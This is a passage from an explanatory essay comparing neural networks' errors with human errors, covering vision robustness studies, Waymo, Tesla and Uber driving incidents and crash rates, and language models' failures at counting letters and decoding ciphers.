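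The order of training can influence people's mistakes too. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which each network received the same 240 trials, in the same order, as one human participant. The networks' mix of strategies was closer to that of people who had followed the same curriculum than to that of people who had followed a different one. Both people and networks also lost some accuracy on a rule as they regained accuracy on its exceptions.

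### Shapes hidden in scenes

A network can score well on the composites without being good at recognising shapes in general. Lu and colleagues therefore used a second test, IllusionBench, which has 6,874 pictures of scenes such as a forest or a medieval village. The elements of each scene are arranged to form a larger shape, such as a cat or a teapot.

| Network | Answers naming the hidden shape |
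|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.71% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 14.32% |
| ResNet-50, most accurate diet | 16.43% |
| Large vision transformer | 17.13% |
| ResNet-50, most shape-driven diet | 36.21% |

The second row shows why the extra test was useful. Training on repainted photographs gives a network a high shape bias on composites, but the network rarely found the hidden shapes. It had apparently learned to ignore misleading texture but not to assemble a shape from scattered parts.

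The most shape-driven network, trained here on ImageNet, also named the scene much less often than the others, in 20% of its answers compared with roughly 60%. About 44% of its answers matched neither the shape nor the scene. Lu and colleagues say people find these shapes without effort, so the network still falls far short of human performance.

It also beat three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o at 15.17% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21.24%. This comparison means little. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly told these models to look for the shape, but in the prompt they published, they only asked the model to act as an ImageNet classifier and choose one of 1,000 labels, so naming the scene was a reasonable response. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also well behind current models.

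### Corrupted and attacked images

The diet made networks considerably more robust to common kinds of image damage. Lu and colleagues tested the balanced version on 16 kinds of corruption. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under image-quality problems such as heavy compression. As blur increased, its accuracy on objects and faces fell about as fast as that of 20 people, while the ordinary network's dropped sharply.

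The diet also improved accuracy under adversarial attack. Under the strongest version of a many-step attack, accuracy was 39% with the diet and 11% without it. Under the fast gradient sign method, it was 40% with the diet and 17% without it. However, these attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.001 of the range from black to white, about as little as the weakest attacks tested on VOneNet, so the gains are weak evidence of security.

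Lu and colleagues also list three "black-box attacks" that are really random noise, not aimed at the network's weaknesses. Under one of them, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as adversarially trained networks. Those networks did well against deliberate attacks but took more than four times as long to train. The diet is a quicker way to prepare a network for accidental damage, but adversarial training remains the better-tested defence against an attacker.

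### Whether people learn to be robust

If poor images make networks more robust, they may do the same for people. Tong and Jang (2026), in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, propose that human vision is robust because people learn from often encountering difficult viewing conditions. Networks trained on similar difficulties should then become more robust and more like people. The hypothesis is broader than the developmental diet, because the difficulties continue after infancy. Even healthy adults see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, and objects nearer or farther than the one they are looking at are often out of focus.

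Alternatively, evolution may have supplied a visual system that already filters out noise. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) looked for evidence of learning by training adults to recognise objects in heavy noise. One group practised on animals and another on inanimate objects. Each group became better at recognising new noisy images, but only of the kind it had practised on.

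Standard networks given the same practice improved on both kinds of object. But when the researchers first trained networks on moderate noise, until they were about as accurate as people were before practice, they improved only on the kind they practised on, as people did. This suggests that adults already have a general tolerance of noise that a standard network still has to learn. It doesn't show whether adults learned that tolerance or were born with it, since either would leave them little general improvement to make.

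Children born with cataracts begin to see after surgery, when their eyes are more mature than a newborn's. Cai and colleagues describe studies in which such children could tell faces apart by local features but missed changes in how the features were arranged. This is consistent with the idea that early blur teaches people to use overall shape. But the children also had very little useful vision before surgery, which could have caused the same difficulty.

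Huber and colleagues' results with children suggest that decades of practice are an unlikely source of this robustness. The results provide little evidence about infancy, because the youngest participants were four, and the period of poorest sight is over by then.

The word "ecological" doesn't fit some of the results well. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained networks on several kinds of degraded image. Snow, fog and rain, which people do encounter, improved robustness less than artificial noise, which they hardly ever see. Parde and colleagues think the reason is severity, since milder noise also produced weaker gains. If so, the severity of the degradation matters more than how natural it looks.

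### Do the networks miss the same images?

Lu and colleagues compared their networks with people on shape bias and on how accuracy falls with blur. Cai and colleagues measured robustness, shape bias and the perception of depth. Neither team reports whether the networks miss the same individual images as people or give the same wrong answers. A shape bias of 0.90 doesn't show that they do, since the noise-trained ResNet-50 in Jaini and colleagues' comparison gained shape bias while its kappa with people fell.

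A related 2024 study by Jang and Tong did look at individual images, using the 17 sets of altered images and the human answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected. Error consistency with people was lowest for ordinary networks, higher for those trained with weak blur and highest for those trained with strong blur. Accuracy rose in the same order, which may account for part of the increase in consistency. The same comparison would be easy to run on networks trained with the developmental diet.

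In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) used a measure that depends less on overall accuracy. Twenty people watched each of 800 pictures emerge slowly from noise and pressed a key when they recognised the object. Each picture's threshold was the amount of signal people needed to recognise the object. The researchers calculated similar thresholds for a VGG-19 network and correlated them with the human thresholds.

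The correlation was 0.24 for the standard network and 0.53 for one trained on noisy images. It was 0.94 between random halves of the human group. That figure is hard to match, because averaging over ten people removes most of the differences between individuals, but the gap is still large. Parde and colleagues later found that training on any of the kinds of degraded images they tried brought networks' thresholds closer to people's, and that noisy images brought them closest.

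Noise training also changed which kind of noise was harder for the network. People coped better with independent noise in each pixel than with noise that forms cloudy patches. The noise-trained network did too, but most standard networks did better with the patches. Under heavy pixel noise, the standard networks gave a few answers far too often, especially "hare", "cat" and "couch", while people spread their wrong answers more evenly.

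Changing the training images can therefore make a network's failures on individual images more like people's, as well as rarer. However, the evidence comes from networks that saw blur and noise throughout training, and nobody has yet shown the same effect for the infant-like schedule. Matching thresholds also don't show whether a network gives the same wrong name as a person when both fail.

Poor image quality is only one part of human visual experience. Tong and Jang expect that learning about three-dimensional scenes and shapes will bring networks closer to people. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) offers early support. Its networks learned from sequences of views and information about the observer's movement, and they matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. However, networks can be as accurate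 as people and still make quite different errors.

### Training on human judgments

The developmental diet uses no human answers. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained networks on human judgments of similarity instead. They began with an existing set of choices in which people had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. A network can make the same choice by calculating how similar its internal responses to each pair are:

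probability that a pair belongs together = e^(similarity of that pair) / sum of e^(similarity) over all three pairs

If the three pairs of pictures have similarities of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the picture outside the first pair is most likely the odd one out.

The researchers adjusted a large network's responses until these probabilities matched people's choices, including how divided people were. They then used this "teacher" network to label far more ImageNet triplets than people could have. Finally, they fine-tuned other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

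The researchers tested the results against new judgments from 473 people. The table shows how often the networks chose the same picture as the majority. Guessing would match the majority 33% of the time. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of triplet | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
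| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gain was on broad distinctions. One standard network had placed lizards near plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and fine-tuning moved them towards other animals. The networks could exceed the human figure because the test rewards the most typical answer, and individual people sometimes deviate from it. Fine-tuned networks also tended to be less certain about the triplets that took people longer to judge.

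The researchers trained these networks to agree with people, so results on other tasks are more telling. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier. Networks trained on ecoset matched people's similarity judgments poorly, so choosing categories that matter to people was not enough to produce agreement.

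This method gets closer to individual human responses than the developmental diet does, but an odd-one-out choice has no correct answer, so a network that agrees with people on it isn't sharing an error with them. The ImageNet-A result counts only correct answers, so it can't be used to tell whether the remaining mistakes became more human. Muttenthaler and colleagues would not want a network to copy people in everything, because human judgment has flaws and contradictions. They suggest looking for ways to learn from what people know without learning their mistakes.

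## Driverless cars: fewer crashes, unfamiliar mistakes

A driverless car's software must recognise objects, predict how other road users will move, and choose a path among them. A strange error can begin at any of these steps. In autumn 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

Waymo reported eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None led to a collision or an injury. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so the last three incidents happened despite the update.

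Around the same time, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder of a San Francisco freeway while trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited this incident and another in which three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that closure to 5 November, so these may not be the same three cars as on 9 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

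On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which seem to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall here means changing their software or operating rules. It had no final fix for closed lanes by the end of the month, and the cars stayed off freeways.

### What went wrong inside the cars

Waymo had already recalled its cars for the same problem in June. The fullest account of the cause is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Manufacturers write these reports, so the explanation is Waymo's own.

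In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Failing to recognise the zone would be an error of perception, like the ones in the image experiments. The wrong priority is a different kind of error, because a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them. Elliot Slade, a passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said the car began behaving erratically as it approached a place where the lanes merged, which fits the second explanation. But the report joins the two reasons with "and/or", so it is unclear which one applied to which car. The June update addressed both,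 and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

Other recalls show more clearly that a car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to drive through.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a more surprising failure. Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no such failures until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the stopped car was in the bus's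 way, and the feature moved the car on.

People also pass stopped school buses. An association of American school transport directors has estimated, from surveys of bus drivers, that motorists do so illegally tens of millions of times a year. This is therefore a familiar error with an unfamiliar cause. People usually pass a bus because they are inattentive, impatient or unsure of the rule. It would be odd for a person to stop correctly and then drive past the children's crossing out of courtesy to the bus driver.

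The second recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Most drivers would assume the officer was still there. The published account doesn't explain how the software handled the officer's disappearance, so it is too early to blame a lack of memory.

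### Learned parts and written rules

None of the three full or partial NHTSA reports identifies which components are neural networks and which are rules written by engineers. Predicting other drivers' behaviour is usually learned, while a feature for giving way to buses could be learned or written by hand. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design in which training can adjust the components together, but the system also produces an explicit record of objects and road features that other software can use to check a planned path.

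The safety researcher Philip Koopman describes Waymo as having switched to end-to-end learning. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he points out that the company kept operating after quick fixes for flooding, school buses and construction zones, and that more incidents followed each time. He asks whether end-to-end learning makes such faults harder to fix, but doesn't answer the question.

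An engineer can add a written rule against crossing a line of cones and read it afterwards. To change a trained network, however, engineers usually add examples and train it again, which alters many weights at once. They then have to test whether the car avoids closures it has never encountered and whether its behaviour has changed anywhere else.

The school-bus failure shows that dividing a system into parts doesn't remove the difficulty, since a change to one component caused trouble in another that nobody had altered. Waymo's fix may not have worked. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into further school-bus violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The autumn freeway incidents also came after the June recall. In both cases the repair may have covered the situations that engineers had studied but missed others that people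 would regard as the same.

Tesla's driver-assistance software is a closer test of end-to-end training, because Tesla uses the term itself. Version 12 of Full Self-Driving reached most eligible customers in 2024. According to Tesla's release notes, it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a single end-to-end network for city streets. A person must still supervise the car.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with Tesla's driving software in use, including 14 crashes. In six of the crashes, the car had run a red light. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and the agency noted that Tesla had since acted to correct the problem there. An inattentive human driver could run a red light anywhere, but repeated failures at one intersection suggest that something about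 the place, such as the position of the signals, triggered the software's error.

An earlier NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024, covered four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. That death is weak evidence about end-to-end training because it happened in November 2023, before version 12 was generally available.

Neither investigation isolates the effect of the training method. The documents that opened them list reports and allegations but don't establish which part of the software failed. Human supervision also complicates the comparison, because the crash record omits software errors that a person corrected in time, and the crashes it does include also involve that person's failure to intervene. A fair test would run the older and newer software through the same situations and compare their failures.

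### How one pedestrian lost her predicted path

The clearest public record of how a driving system's internal steps led to a death concerns an older design. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs what the software calculated. The table simplifies that record.

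| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
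| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car was about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, when its radar first detected her, which was early enough for it to stop. With steady braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 28 metres, not counting the distance travelled before the brakes reached full force.

The unstable classifications did so much damage because the rest of the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the label changed. Herzberg was moving steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object. If the label stayed the same for a moment, the software could estimate a path again, but it assumed that anything labeled a vehicle or bicycle in that lane would travel along the lane. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

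The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency action for one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After that delay, it would brake at full strength only if that could prevent the collision entirely. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert.

Only the changing labels look like a learning error. Trained networks normally classify objects from sensor data, and this one may have seen few examples of people pushing bicycles across a dark road. Discarding the object's history, making no allowance for crossing pedestrians and the delay were design errors. A better classifier might have prevented the death, but so might a program that kept tracking a moving object it could not identify.

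People take that last ability for granted. A driver might well have failed to see Herzberg in the dark. But a driver who had watched something move towards the car's lane for five seconds would not forget that movement on deciding that it was a bicycle after all. The misclassification alone was fairly ordinary, but it was strange for the program to disregard her earlier movement when it changed the classification.

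The safety driver also failed to watch the road, looking at a phone until about a second before impact. The investigators named this inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor management of safety among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver was therefore the main protection against errors by software still under development, in a job that made it easy to stop paying attention.

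### What the crash rates show

We need crash rates, not just descriptions of strange failures, to judge whether a driverless car is more dangerous than a human driver. The best independent estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

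Crash records for automated cars and human drivers are hard to compare. Federal rules require companies to report even very minor crashes involving automated cars, while the data on human drivers come from state databases of crashes reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each automated crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They classed only 22% as reportable or possibly reportable, and two thirds of those happened with no driver in the car.

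TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate was lower for most kinds of crash and in three of the four cities:

| Crash type or city | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
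| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | Slightly higher |

The figures cover about 50 million driverless miles, which implies roughly 64 crashes. If crashes occur independently, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, still far below the human figure. The numbers for a single city are much smaller, and IIHS attributed the Austin result to the low mileage there.

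The greater doubts concern whether the crash data for Waymo and human drivers are comparable. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller difference may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes should be reported to the police. The researchers' judgments could have been wrong in either direction. But people often don't report minor crashes even when they should, which would make the human crash rate look too low and the comparison too unfavorable to Waymo.

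Where and how the cars drove matters too. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a report by the website Electrek, lists several differences:

- Waymo's cars did not use freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. If the human mileage includes freeways, this favours the human drivers.
- Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, against 8% of human crashes. Slower crashes cause fewer injuries.
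- Nearly half of Waymo's miles were without passengers, so there were fewer people in the cars to be hurt.
- A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. This could mean that the cars have trouble at night, or only that they do more of their driving then.

The low speeds and empty seats cast more doubt on the injury figure than on the overall crash rate. Empty seats also don't easily explain the large gap in rear-end collisions, so the cars probably do crash less often on the streets where IIHS studied them. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

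The study provides little evidence about closed freeway lanes, because its data come from cars that were not using freeways. Even with freeway data, a crash rate would have missed the incidents of autumn 2026, which put road workers at risk but involved no crashes. No one has published a rate for human drivers entering the same kinds of closure, so it's unknown whether Waymo's cars do it more often than people.

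Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Rivers gives Waymo's figure for serious crashes as 95% fewer. The company has an interest in these results, but the IIHS estimate for injuries, 81%, is almost the same as Waymo's.

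Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, or only about three per 270 million. A driving record of that length might not reveal a rare fault that could kill several people at once.

### Different causes, and faults that spread

Driverless cars don't fail in many of the ways people do. In a 2015 report for NHTSA, Santokh Singh analysed 5,470 crashes that investigators had studied in detail between 2005 and 2007. In 94% of them, the last failure in the chain of events was the driver's. Of these failures, 41% were errors of recognition, mostly from inattention or distraction, and 33% were errors of decision, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Another 7% involved drivers who had fallen asleep, become ill or been unable to act for some other reason. Alcohol plays a part in about 30% of American traffic deaths.

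Software doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone, and the IIHS results are consistent with this. The largest reduction was in running into the vehicle ahead, a crash that constant attention can often prevent. Leaving aside differences between cities, the smallest reduction was in being hit from behind, which depends largely on the other driver.

Software fails for reasons that have little to do with alertness. In the cases above, a network gave unstable labels, a program discarded useful information, or two features worked against each other. These faults can occur on a clear day with every sensor working. The same program will also tend to fail again when the same situation returns, whereas a tired driver who misses a sign one day will probably see it the next.

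Every car with that program shares the fault. Suppose 100 human drivers pass a lane closure and each independently has a 1% chance of driving into it. On average one of them will, and the chance that seven or more do is less than one in 10,000. Suppose instead that 100 cars run identical software that misreads one closure in every 100. The average is still one car per closure, but all 100 drive into the same closure and none into the other 99. Error consistency, measured by kappa, is 0 among the human drivers and 1 among the cars.

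Real traffic lies in between. People follow one another into badly marked lanes, and two driverless cars never arrive with exactly the same vehicles around them. But the seven entries on 18 May and the five Phoenix entries on 19 April look much more like a shared fault than separate lapses. Such clustering also makes crash statistics less certain than they seem, because the usual margins of error assume that crashes are independent.

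Shared software also lets a company correct a whole fleet quickly. Waymo updated all 3,871 cars in its June recall within two weeks, and no campaign could change the habits of that many human drivers that fast. But a single release had also sent the new prediction method, and with it the school-bus fault, to every driverless car in the fleet. The safety of shared software depends on how soon the company notices a new fault and whether it keeps the cars away from similar situations until it has tested a repair.

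The danger also grows if someone causes the situation on purpose, because an adversarial example that worked on one car would probably work on others with the same software. With human drivers, a trick that deceives one may fail on the next.

### A driver modelled on a worm

Some researchers have tried to make driving networks more dependable by copying a small nervous system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues modelled a lane-keeping network on the worm's wiring.

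Ordinary convolutional layers reduce each camera image to 32 numbers. These feed 19 worm-inspired neurons with 253 connections, arranged in stages like those that link sensation to movement in the worm. Twelve neurons combine the inputs, six act as a command stage, and the last one sets the steering angle. The whole network has about 75,000 adjustable weights, most of them outside the 19 neurons, while comparable driving networks may have millions.

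The neurons also change over time in a way that standard units do not. *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, a 2021 paper by Hasani, Lechner and others, gives a general form of the equation:

rate of change of x = −(1/τ + f) × x + f × A

Here x is the neuron's activity, and τ is the time it takes to respond when it has no input. f depends on the input and the network's activity, and A is the level towards which the input pulls the neuron. Suppose τ is 1 second. With a weak input (f = 0.25), the neuron settles at 0.2 × A with a time constant of 0.8 seconds. With a strong input (f = 4), it settles at 0.8 × A with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. A neuron can therefore smooth out weak, flickering signals and still respond quickly to strong ones.

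The researchers trained the image layers and the worm-inspired neurons together to reproduce human drivers' steering. Although the network was brain-inspired, it got its weights from the same kind of end-to-end training as competing networks.

They then let the network steer a real car on a test road and added random noise to the camera images. As the noise increased, the network left the lane less often than a convolutional network and several standard recurrent ones. Maps of the pixels that most influenced each network showed that it relied mainly on the road ahead and its edges, while the convolutional network relied more on the roadside. The driving result is the stronger evidence because there are doubts about what such maps can explain.

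The test covered only lane following, so the network didn't have to interpret cones, police officers or pedestrians. It also used random noise, which is much easier to withstand than a deliberate attack, as the work on simulated visual cortex showed. The network differed from the networks it was compared with in its wiring, neuron equations and size, so the gain can't be attributed to the worm's wiring alone.

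Later work tested larger changes. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained related networks to fly a drone towards a target, using recordings of a human pilot in a forest. They tested the drone in scenes unlike those in training (out-of-distribution inputs), such as the forest in other seasons and an urban setting. The liquid networks performed better than the standard recurrent networks in the comparison. One likely reason is that they relied more on the target and less on its surroundings, which would make them less prone to shortcuts.

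Neither study compared the networks' errors with people's. Lechner and colleagues measured how far the network's steering was from a human driver's on recorded roads, but the average difference can be small even if the difference on a particular bend is large. Researchers could have people and networks drive the same simulated road with the same noise, and record where each leaves the lane. They could then calculate kappa for each stretch of road and compare it with the kappa between pairs of human drivers.

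## Language models: errors that come from predicting text

Language models are trained end to end, like image classifiers, but the label for each example is the next piece of text. Given "She posted the", a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the text continued with "letter", training adjusts the weights to make "letter" more probable. To write an answer, the model selects a next piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

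In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that being trained to predict text explains many of language models' odd failures. They compare these failures to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Developers also train most models to follow instructions, and many to reason at length before answering. This extra training has made the failures below rarer but has not removed all of them.

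### Counting letters that arrive as tokens

A network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, and replaces each with a number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), the resulting vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words.

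For a long time, language models famously failed to count the r's in "strawberry". *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) gives the split that GPT-4's tokenizer makes:

| Token | Number the model receives | r's in the token |
|---|---|---|
| str | 496 | 1 |
| aw | 675 | 0 |
| berry | 15717 | 2 |

The token number for "berry", 15717, does not show that the word contains two r's. Inside a sentence, "strawberry" may not even be split into smaller tokens. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* lists the eight tokens that GPT-4o receives for "How many R's are in strawberry?", and one of them, 101830, is the whole word with the space before it.

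Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the number of r's in each of its tokens. A model that had learned how many r's each token contains could therefore add 1, 0 and 2. Models do learn a lot about spelling. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, it spelled 99.9% correctly.

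A reader's comment on *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* compares the model to a person who hears the word "strawberry". The person doesn't hear individual letters either, yet knows the spelling and can count the letters step by step from memory. But a model that answers at once has to produce the total without writing the letters down. The commenter found that even GPT-3.5, an older model, counted correctly when told exactly which steps to follow.

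Researchers disagree about how much tokens contribute to letter-counting errors. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models. The best, GPT-4o, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time. The number of tokens in a word had almost no relationship with accuracy (an average correlation of −0.05). The number of times the letter occurred correlated more strongly (−0.31). *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) also found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once, and it attributes the errors to the counting itself.

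Uzan and Pinter's models located the last occurrence of a letter only 32% of the time on average, and they did worse when the letter was inside a longer token. Hiding letters inside tokens therefore seems to interfere more with locating them than with counting them.

When a model miscounts the letters in a word, it may sometimes just be giving a common answer. Most letters appear in a given word once or not at all, so "1" is a good guess for a model that cannot count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most questions and did little better than chance.

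### What newer models still get wrong

By November 2025, the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still made mistakes on small variations of it. Gemini failed when "strawberry" had an extra r and the question included a distracting remark. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count in general.

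The newest GPT models apparently still process text as tokens. Willison (2026) describes an experiment in which seven of them, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, reported identical token counts for 31 test inputs.

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 video in which ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four. The system spelled the word out letter by letter and still said three. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could have passed the question to a stronger model but didn't. The fact that letters are normally hidden from the model can't fully explain this error, because the system had just listed them. It may have repeated "three" because it had already given that answer earlier in the conversation, and text in which a speaker repeats a claim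 is more probable than text in which the speaker keeps changing it.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic results for eight models of 2 billion to 32 billion weights that anyone can download. One task was to count the characters in a word. Without written-out reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. But words with more tokens tend to be longer, so length may account for much of the drop.

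Comparing English words with random strings of the same length avoids this problem. Tokenizers cut random strings into shorter pieces, averaging about 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English words. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons across the tasks showed a clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those. A person would be unlikely to find "xqfb" easier to work with than "door", so this is an unfamiliar kind of error.

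Reasoning did not always help. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes dropped from 95.2% to 88.6% when reasoning was switched on. The hardest task was to copy the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. This failure is less alien than it looks, since most people would also lose count within the first thousand characters.

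None of these models is among the largest of late 2026, which probably do better. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a one-line program to count the letters. But it has to do so without being told, and the voice mode's failure shows that a system with access to a better method may still answer without using it.

### One cipher, likely and unlikely sentences

Even a model that has information about the letters may give an answer that reads well instead of the right one. McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding a message means moving every letter back 13 places, whether the message is a sensible sentence or gibberish.

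The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They used another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length that kept the sentence grammatical. Finally, they shuffled all but the first and last words of each altered sentence.

| Probability of the sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
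| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly and 13% of the low-probability ones. Its errors tended to be readable. In one message, it decoded "Annathon" as "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users". Each substitute has the same number of letters as the original, so the model had kept some information from the cipher and filled in the rest with plausible words.

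McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given the coded message, is proportional to:

probability of the coded message given the answer × probability of the answer as ordinary text

If the model applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that it applies the cipher imperfectly, and the first factor is only 100 times larger for the right answer than for a near miss. The right answer then gets a probability of 99% if the two are equally likely as text, but only 9% if the near miss is 1,000 times more likely.

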